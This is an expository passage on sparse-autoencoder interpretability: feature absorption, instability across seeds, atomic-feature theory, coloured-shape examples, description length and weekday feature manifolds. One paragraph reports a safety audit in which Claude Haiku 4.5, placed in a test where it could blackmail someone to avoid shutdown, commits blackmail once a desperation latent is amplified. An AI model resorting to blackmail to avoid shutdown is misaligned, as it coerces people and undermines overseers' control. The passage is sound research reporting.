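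Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, where a represents "starts with S" and b represents "short". The activation for the word "short" is a + b. If the dictionary contains a and b, two latents fire with a total strength of 2. If it contains a and (a + b)/√2 instead, one latent fires with a strength of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. With the second dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" must not fire on "short", because the SAE would then add a twice. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss in a simple case where one feature occurs only with another.

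They also produced it in a toy experiment with four features in perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all perfectly. When one feature occurred only if another was present, the SAE learned a latent for the broader feature that switched off whenever the narrower one appeared. The other two features were unaffected.

In the Gemma example, the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they first deleted the part of the latent that lay along the probe direction, setting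 the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model still uses the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that appears to represent this property does not fire.

Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. In another Gemma dictionary, the letter L was split into one latent for lowercase and one for uppercase. This split is easy to understand, and a researcher who finds both latents can combine them. A latent with absorbed exceptions looks complete on most examples but fails on a few words that a researcher would probably not think to check. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, and they concluded that changing these settings was unlikely to remove it.

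### Different random seeds

An SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed used to set its initial weights, even when the dictionary's size stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

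Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained with different random seeds on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

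Leask and colleagues, by contrast, found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. The training method explains much of the gap. Paulo and Belrose noted that earlier studies with agreement above 90% had used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, while most of their own SAEs were TopK SAEs. When they used an L1 penalty, agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds was higher. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active, and it rose with longer training.

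Comparing runs from two seeds shows how many latents they share, but not how reliably any particular latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The average is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The two studies used different models, studied different parts of them and trained dictionaries of different sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the writing directions.

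The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction. They fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of the unstable latents, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

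The unstable latents are not just noise, because together they occupy a part of the activation space that is similar from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different seeds pick different directions within the same region. They tested the idea on artificial data that had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared under nearly every seed, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but the real case is less extreme, because GPT-2's unstable latents span many more dimensions than a plane. They effectively occupy about 59–65% as many dimensions as the whole activation space does, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

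Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on random networks can yield plausible interpretations. One likely reason is that random weights preserve some information about which words are in the input, so a latent can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a latent is a feature of the trained model.

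Stability across seeds is better evidence, but SAE training can produce the same error with every seed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Yet an L1 penalty produced absorption in the toy experiment above.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a true list. They postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of M fixed directions of length 1, each scaled by its strength. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. They call the features in this sum atomic features, or atoms. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions.

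The directions must also satisfy a condition that makes the atoms recoverable: no combination of up to 2K directions may cancel out or come close to it. More exactly, if v is a list of strengths with at most 2K nonzero entries, the sum of the directions weighted by those strengths must be at least γ times as long as v, for some fixed γ above zero. The limit is 2K because two inputs with K active atoms each can differ in up to 2K strengths. If no such difference cancels out, two different sets of strengths can never produce the same activation. The pentagon of the toy model meets this condition when only one feature is active at a time, but not when two can be active, because A + C − 0.618B is zero.

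So far, this guarantees a unique set of strengths only once the directions are known. Peng and colleagues' first theorem concerns the directions themselves, and it needs the inputs to be rich. For every set of K atoms, there must be inputs in which only those atoms are active, and their strengths must vary so freely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all. Suppose that a rival dictionary meets the same condition on cancelling and also describes every activation exactly. Then:

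- It can't describe every input with fewer than K active entries.
- If it has M entries and uses at most K at a time, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M entries, some inputs need at least 2K of them.

The proof starts from the fact that finitely many lower-dimensional spaces can't cover a larger one. The activations built from any K atoms fill a K-dimensional space, and the rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of entries to build them from, so a single set must be able to build them all. Each atom is therefore a fixed combination of entries in the rival dictionary. If the rival uses fewer than 2K entries for every activation, a counting argument pairs each atom with a different entry, so the rival has at least M entries. Peng and colleagues verified their theoretical results with the proof checker Lean.

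One analogy is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word to cancel the sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks occur in enough combinations, separate words are more efficient.

The theorem leaves open that a larger dictionary using at least K entries at a time could also describe the activations exactly. It also does not show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Richness is also very hard to satisfy. It fails whenever one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S, and it fails for objects that can have only one colour and one shape.

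### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list of atoms, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most frequent. A dictionary of m entries recovers every atom for which

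pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most frequent. A larger dictionary keeps the atoms that a smaller one was guaranteed to find.

The principle requires the SAE to come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error and to allow exactly K active entries. It also requires that no atom always occurs with another and that the strengths are well spread out. The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², for example, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to contain only about 5.7 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

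A third theorem extends the principle to families in which a narrow feature implies a broad one. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire when the broad feature is present and others that fire for each narrow one. The exact directions remain undetermined. If a and b are the directions of the broad and narrow features and p and c are their strengths, then for any number λ

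pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa)

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a different direction for the narrow feature.

This identity also explains how the theorem can be consistent with absorption. With λ = −1, the narrow latent has the direction a + b and the broad latent has the strength p − c. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, both features always had strength 1, so the broad latent dropped to zero whenever the narrow feature appeared. Peng and colleagues assume that the narrow feature is sometimes stronger than the broad one. In that case p − c would sometimes be negative, which an SAE does not allow, so the broad latent keeps firing in all the remaining solutions. They also limit the number of active latents without rewarding the SAE for using fewer than the limit. Experiments are needed to determine which assumptions suit real language models.

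### Three predictions

The theory predicts that many latents in small dictionaries will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share the features frequent in both datasets, and that large dictionaries will contain both broad and narrow features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually so that a search system can compare it with others. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts, raising the number of active latents from 32 for the smaller dictionaries to 128 for the largest.

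To test the first prediction, they looked for each latent of the 4,096-latent dictionaries in all five larger ones. About 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five. Matching latents by the inputs they fired on, instead of by direction, gave 60% and 66%. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

For the second, they trained SAE dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five selections of the data, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Its directions matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%, so the similarity of the datasets doesn't fully explain the overlap between dictionaries.

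The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that broad features lost to splitting will return. Peng and colleagues tested it on prefixes, cities and biological species, and on average the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level of these hierarchies best. For words starting with "a", they measured how often the broad latent in a Gemini dictionary fired on words with four longer prefixes:

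| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048, separate latents had taken over most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each latent's direction mixed the direction for its own prefix with the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. On this account, a small dictionary has one molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule combining each narrow feature with the broad one, and a large one can represent every atom separately.

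However, the larger dictionaries in this test also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip in the middle disappeared. They concluded that splitting may mainly result from too strict a limit on active latents. The example supports their view that broad features need not be lost, but the number of active latents may matter more than dictionary size.

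Molecules could also explain latents that mix several meanings. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. But this analysis uses the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the atoms. It can show that small dictionaries mix what large ones separate, but a dictionary ten times larger might split the stand-ins too.

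### How far the two sides conflict

Much of the evidence fits both views. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs trained on the same model vary, and they say their predictions are consistent with earlier results. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction falls as dictionaries grow. This is also compatible with the recovery principle, since the number of atoms it guarantees grows but the fraction it guarantees may shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fire more often, as one would expect if SAEs recover the frequent atoms reliably and fill the remaining space in different ways.

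Paulo and Belrose treated overlaps of 30% and 42% between seeds as evidence against a universal list, while Peng and colleagues treated overlaps of 26% to 59% between datasets as evidence for shared atoms. The overlaps are similar, but the experiments and expectations differ. An overlap of 40% is low if every SAE is expected to find the same complete list, and high if dictionaries are expected to share almost nothing.

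Most of these comparisons also depend on counting a cosine of 0.7 as a match. In the absorption example, the mixed direction (a + b)/√2 has a cosine of 0.707 with both a and b, so it would match either. This threshold therefore doesn't separate an atom from an equal mixture of two, which makes Peng and colleagues' comparison of when latents fire a useful check.

The two sides disagree about what larger dictionaries will contain. Leask and colleagues expect ever more combinations, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues expect combinations to separate into atoms if enough latents can be active. Their theory implies that the Einstein latent should lose its components for scientists and Germany in a large enough dictionary with the right number of active latents. Repeating the decomposition on such a dictionary would test this directly. But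 nobody knows the right number in advance, so unless researchers choose it by some independent criterion, they could always blame a failed test on the wrong setting.

They may also conflict over the postulate itself. If many features lie in one plane, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, then any three of their directions can cancel out, which the postulate forbids once two or more atoms can be active. The region would then be a real part of the model's representation but have no unique set of directions inside it. Features that form curves, such as the days of the week, raise a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAE features as one of several possible decompositions, and cites the reproducible regions as a case where the stable object may lie at a higher level than the single latent.

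Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, using a vector that is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Their tests provide evidence that certain directions are present and that different SAEs find them, but not that a network uses those directions in its computation. They suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model takes as input and adds to. Researchers could remove a persistent latent there and measure the effect on the model's predictions. They could also repeat the whole comparison on a network with random weights.

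## Three lists of features for one network of coloured shapes

Even if every SAE trained on a model learned the same dictionary, that dictionary might explain the model poorly. A list of features can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still divide the activations in a way that has little to do with how later layers use them. This is easiest to see in an imaginary network that we can describe completely.

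Each picture given to the network shows one red, green or blue shape, which is a circle, a triangle or a square. One of the network's layers has six perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each colour and one for each shape. For a red circle, the layer's activation is red + circle, where each word stands for its direction. No other detail of the picture affects this layer. The training set contained 900 pictures, 100 for each combination of colour and shape.

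We can describe this layer with at least three lists of features. The first has an entry for each of the six properties, the second for each of the nine colour-shape pairs, and the third for each training picture.

| | Properties | Pairs | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 6 | 9 | 900 |
| Active entries per input | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total strength of active entries | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Bits needed to specify an input | 3.17 | 3.17 | 9.81 |
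| Entries for 100 colours and 100 shapes | 200 | 10,000 | one per picture |
| Has entries for an unseen pair | yes | no | no |

Versions of this example have circulated for decades. In a 2023 note on its interpretability website, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic borrowed coloured shapes from a 1989 work by Thorpe. It treated colours and shapes as one set of features and colour-shape pairs as another. Lewis Smith used three colours and three shapes in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) to warn that an SAE with too many latents could memorise the nine combinations instead of learning the six properties. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot understand why this is the opposite of a number system. Lawrence Chan, who has also worked on mechanistic interpretability, uses red and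 blue eggs and cubes, and includes the option of a separate feature for every picture.

### What sparsity rewards

All three lists rebuild every training activation perfectly, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. Reconstruction error can also be misleading when reconstruction is imperfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

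Sparsity does distinguish the lists, but it favours pairs over properties, because the pair list needs one active entry instead of two. An L1 penalty favours the pair list for the same reason it favoured the single "dog outdoors" entry. A TopK SAE needs two active latents to use the property list, since with only one it would have to leave out either the colour or the shape. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs with too few active latents learn incorrect features, and that most SAEs in use have too few.

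Entries for combinations can also take the place of other features, as Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* Suppose that an SAE has three latents for three features, which have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 when present. Two of the features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. The SAE could give each feature a latent, or it could have one latent for each common feature when it occurs alone, one for the two together, and none for the rare feature. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the second arrangement has the lower loss if the combination occurs more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature.

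### Why the uniqueness theorem does not apply

When its conditions hold, the uniqueness theorem that Peng and colleagues proved allows no exact dictionary with fewer active entries than the atomic one. If the six properties are the atoms, each input has two active atoms. The pair list describes the same inputs exactly with one active entry, so one of the conditions must fail and the theorem does not rule out the pair list.

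The richness condition fails, since it requires here that every pair of atoms occur together, without any others, in freely varying strengths. Red and green never occur together in our network. Red and circle do, but only with strengths (1, 1), because each property is either on or off.

Without richness, even the list of six properties is not unique. Adding half of the red direction to every colour direction and subtracting the same amount from every shape direction gives another exact list, also with six entries and two active at a time. For example, the new "green" is green + 0.5 × red and the new "circle" is circle − 0.5 × red, so their sum is still green + circle. The same cancellation happens for every other pair of colour and shape. But steering with the new "green" would also add some red. The activations determine how to change green into red, but not the direction of green itself.

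If strengths varied freely, so that a picture could be strongly red and faintly circular, the pair list would fail, because each of its entries has a fixed ratio of colour to shape. The six properties would then be the only exact list with six entries and at most two active. The activations for each colour-shape pair would fill part of a plane, so a list with two active entries would need two entries in each of the nine planes, or 18 places to fill. Six entries can fill them only if each lies in three planes, and the only lines shared by three planes are the six property directions. This list would be unique even though red and green never occur together, so richness is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. It therefore matters whether a real model's features are simply on or off, or vary in strength.

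### Description length

Sparsity measures how many entries are active but not how long the list is. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting both. To send a network's activations to someone else, you would send the list once and then, for each input, the active entries and their strengths. The description length is the total number of bits in this message, and if two lists are equally accurate, we should prefer the one with the shorter description.

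With L active entries out of D, and B bits for the strength of each, an input costs at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

bits. Our properties are on or off, so B is zero. The formula gives 2 × log₂ 6, or 5.17 bits, for the properties and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for the pairs. However, this overcharges the property list, because it leaves room for impossible messages such as "red and green". If the receiver knows that every picture has one colour and one shape, the cost is log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, which equals log₂ 9. The two lists are equally good at describing inputs, so the size of the dictionary decides between them. With k colours and k shapes, the property list has 2k entries and the pair list has k². The picture list is worse on both counts. It uses 6.64 bits per input to specify which of 100 pictures the network received, although the layer responds to all of them in the same way.

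This result depends on colours and shapes being independent. If every circle were red, every triangle green and every square blue, three pair entries would be enough and each input would take only 1.58 bits to send. Ayonrinde and colleagues work out when a combination should have its own entry. Suppose, for example, that two features are each present in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, sending them as separate yes-or-no answers takes 0.938 bits per input, and adding an entry for the combination raises this to 0.954. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, the extra entry lowers the number of bits to 0.685. The extra entry reduces the average number of active entries in both cases, so a pure sparsity criterion would always favour splitting.

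The two criteria also favour different descriptions of hierarchies. Sparsity favours separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", since only one is ever active. But it always takes fewer bits to first send whether something is an animal, then send whether it is a bird only if it is an animal. In feature absorption, a broad latent stops firing on a narrow case, which reduces the number of active entries but loses this hierarchy.

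Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active for each token. With 7 bits per strength, each token takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activations. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

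They also trained SAEs of different sizes on pictures of handwritten digits, choosing settings that gave the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and fragments, while large ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The dictionary with the shortest description contained strokes that several digits could share. These strokes are like the property list, and whole digits are like the picture list.

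A short description, however, is not always easy to understand. A zip file is shorter than the original document but does not help anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that people can understand each entry without knowing which others are active. The explanation of a whole activation is then the sum of the explanations of its parts. Whether "red" and "circle" meet this requirement depends on what the network does with them.

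### Matching the network's own steps

Nothing so far has depended on the later layers. Suppose there are two networks with identical activations in the layer we have been studying. One names the colour and the shape, reading each separately. The other assigns an unrelated price to each of the nine pairs. Its next layer has nine neurons, one of which computes

ReLU(red + circle − 1)

where the words now stand for the strengths of the two properties. This neuron outputs 1 for a red circle and 0 for every other picture, and the other eight detect the other pairs in the same way.

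The property list explains the naming network simply, with one rule for each colour and one for each shape. In the pricing network, the price of a red circle is not the sum of an effect of red and an effect of circle, so the pair list is a better guide to what the network does after the shared layer. An SAE trained on that layer would receive the same activations from both networks, so its results could not show which list suits which network.

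Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's. A table of the 900 pictures and their names would be behaviourally faithful to the naming network on the training set, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's.

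Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition compares the activations that the explanation implies at each layer with the real ones, over a chosen set of inputs. On the nine training pairs, the property list and the pair list imply identical activations in our layer, so this comparison cannot distinguish them. But the definition also requires the explanation to match the network's causal structure at each stage, which we can test by intervening. If we remove the red direction from the activation for a red circle, the naming network still recognises a circle. In the pricing network, the same change makes all nine neurons output zero, and there is no price. We could predict the first result from the property list and the second from the pair list.

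We can also test the lists on a pair that neither network received in training. Suppose this pair is the blue square, so the pair list has eight entries and the pricing network has eight detectors. The activation for a blue square is blue + square, which the property list rebuilds exactly. With one active entry, the pair list can explain at most a quarter of the activation's squared length, using a half-strength version of a pair that shares one property with the blue square, such as a blue circle. It needs four active entries to explain two thirds, and the rebuilt activation then contains traces of red, green, circle and triangle.

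The naming network would probably handle a blue square, since it detects blue and square separately. The pricing network would not, because none of its detectors would fire. Someone who explained the pricing network with the property list could therefore wrongly expect it to generalise. It is useful for a list of features to cover an unseen input only if the network treats that input as the list implies.

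### Two latents for green

The same problem arises in large models. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two active latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, had almost identical descriptions. Both fired on the word "green" in similar contexts, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other had no effect on it.

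The two latents had different effects because they were connected to different later latents. The one that changed the answer led to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led mainly to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits that specify colours on web pages. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The network does use the second latent, but for a different task, so a latent's activity on a prompt is poor evidence that it contributes to the answer.

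To see how well descriptions predict use, they collected ten groups of three to five latents. The latents in a group looked similar, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, different information about the latents and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to have the effect. They scored the correct latent's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

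| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Information about connections helped, but the predictions were still poor. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose latents that looked alike, so the usual descriptions may work better on ordinary latents. Also, if other latents do the same job as a latent that matters, inhibiting it alone may not change the answer. Still, these cases show that two entries can share a description and have different roles, just as the same colour direction had different roles in our naming and pricing networks.

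The distinction also matters when researchers audit a model for dangerous behaviour. Goel and colleagues examined several latents related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the test and refused to take part. Strengthening one of the latents made the model commit blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The latent that caused blackmail was connected to latents for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to latents for discussing it.

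### How the choice depends on the researcher

The best list can differ from one criterion to another, and how much each criterion matters depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations value-laden for this reason. Someone who wants to nudge a model's answers may be satisfied with a rough explanation, but someone who wants to guarantee that a safety-critical system will behave well needs a much more precise one. How to measure precision also depends on the purpose. We might measure the error in the rebuilt activations or the change in the network's final answers, and the two measures can rank the same lists differently.

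Explanations are also theory-laden, meaning that they depend on researchers' concepts and assumptions. Training an SAE assumes that features are linear and sparse, although the method may seem purely data-driven. Choosing a TopK SAE also assumes that features are seldom both weak and important. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that SAEs miss concepts whose structure does not fit their design, and argues that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". In our example, a researcher who allowed only one active latent would find pairs in the naming network too, and might mistake this for a discovery about the network.

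A faithful list could also be impossible for people to understand. The entries "red", "red circle" and "picture 614" are all easy to grasp, but a network might depend on variables that correspond to no human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these variables alien concepts if people could never understand them, even with good explanations. Much of mechanistic interpretability relies on alien concepts being rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they are, but give no argument for this.

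### Realism and pragmatism about features

In Chan's pragmatic view, features range from memorised examples, through groups of similar cases, to the variables of the network's actual algorithm, and each kind can be useful. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that they expect a program to treat alike, then test each class. Pair features allow the same approach. If a network's internal behaviour differs between pairs but is similar within each pair, we can check nine cases instead of every possible picture, even if the network computes with colours and shapes rather than pairs.

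Memorised examples can be the right units too. A language model may have memorised the birthdays of thousands of celebrities, and no general rule connects the names with the dates. A list with one entry for each fact would accurately describe what the model has learned. The pricing network is a small example, since its nine prices follow no rule.

A realist would reply that a network computes with some variables and not others, and that a list of the wrong ones will predict its behaviour badly in new situations. Chan accepts that an explanation built on variables the network does not use will probably generalise differently from the network. A thought experiment popular among interpretability researchers illustrates the objection with a network that draws animals by setting fifty attributes, such as furriness and tail length. An SAE might find latents for giraffes and elephants, and a larger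 one might find a latent for fat giraffes. But the right values of the fifty attributes would make the network draw a unicorn, even if it had never received a picture of one, and a list of familiar animals would give us no reason to expect this.

Defenders of SAEs answer that language models perform many tasks besides drawing animals, and that a dictionary has limited room for each. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, learning every pair would take 9,800 more latents than learning each colour and shape separately, and the SAE could use those latents for something else. This limit may keep many combinations out of the dictionary. But frequent combinations can still displace rare features, as Till argues, so the limit does not guarantee that an SAE will find the variables a network uses.

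Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that because networks make accurate predictions about new data, their representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They also argue that if an explanation of a network predicts its activations at every layer and remains accurate under interventions, it is probably close to the network's real mechanism. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as the variables of the computation, and that each network has a unique ideal explanation.

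The argument is persuasive only when an explanation succeeds where its rivals fail. The property list and the pair list predict the same activations on the nine training pairs, so both would succeed there even if the network computed with only one of them. To choose between them, researchers need tests such as showing the network the unseen blue square or removing red. In a large model, they may not know which rival explanation to test against.

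Agreement between independently developed vocabularies could be further evidence for realism. Peng and colleagues mention Swadesh lists, which contain concepts that have words in nearly all languages, such as "five", "knee", "river" and "to drink". They suggest that the need for short, efficient descriptions pushes different vocabularies towards the same concepts. But people everywhere also have similar bodies and needs, which could explain much of the overlap. A network has neither, so its vocabulary may not contain our concepts even if it is efficient.

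## Character counts and weekdays as features that form curves

The colours and shapes in the last example were separate items, so a list with one entry for each suited them. Many other properties have an order. Wednesday falls between Tuesday and Thursday, and a line of 42 characters is nearly as long as one of 43. A network could give each value its own direction, represent the value by the strength of a single direction, or arrange the values along a curve so that similar values have similar activations. Researchers call such a curve, or a curved surface for a property that varies in several ways, a feature manifold. They have found feature manifolds in several language models but disagree about whether these refute the view that features are directions.

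### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature with two numbers gives a point in a plane. But any two ordinary features also give a point in a plane when we put them side by side, so the definition needs a test for whether the pair is really one feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups that meet either of these conditions:

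- The groups are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place are an example.
- The groups are never active together. The breed of a dog is an example, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The coordinates are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven points, so most days need both coordinates however we rotate the axes.

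Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come with two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups arranged the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. An SAE that covered a circle's plane with two perpendicular latents would need both to be active for most days. The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE learns many latents that point to different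 parts of the circle, so grouping similar latents can reveal the circle.

Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret. They did not know whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

### Replacing one day with another

Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" were used to test whether models use the weekday and month circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can contain a circle without being able to use it for this task.

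In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues found the circle in the activation for the day's token and moved the activation to another day's point on it. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the plane alone is nearly enough to represent the day.

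They also moved the activation to points all over the plane, on and off the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as we would expect if the angle encodes the day. But seven separate directions in the same plane would give a similar result if later layers output the day whose direction had the largest reading, because that direction is also the closest in angle to the activation.

When Mistral processed phrases such as "very late on Monday", its activations moved from Monday's position towards Tuesday's. This shows that intermediate positions occur, but not that the model uses them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave evidence that Llama 3.1 8B does use such positions. When they gradually moved its activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities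 of its answers changed smoothly.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a feature manifold, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a language model that predicts the next token has to predict the breaks too. People can judge by eye where a line should end, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which do not include the length of each token.

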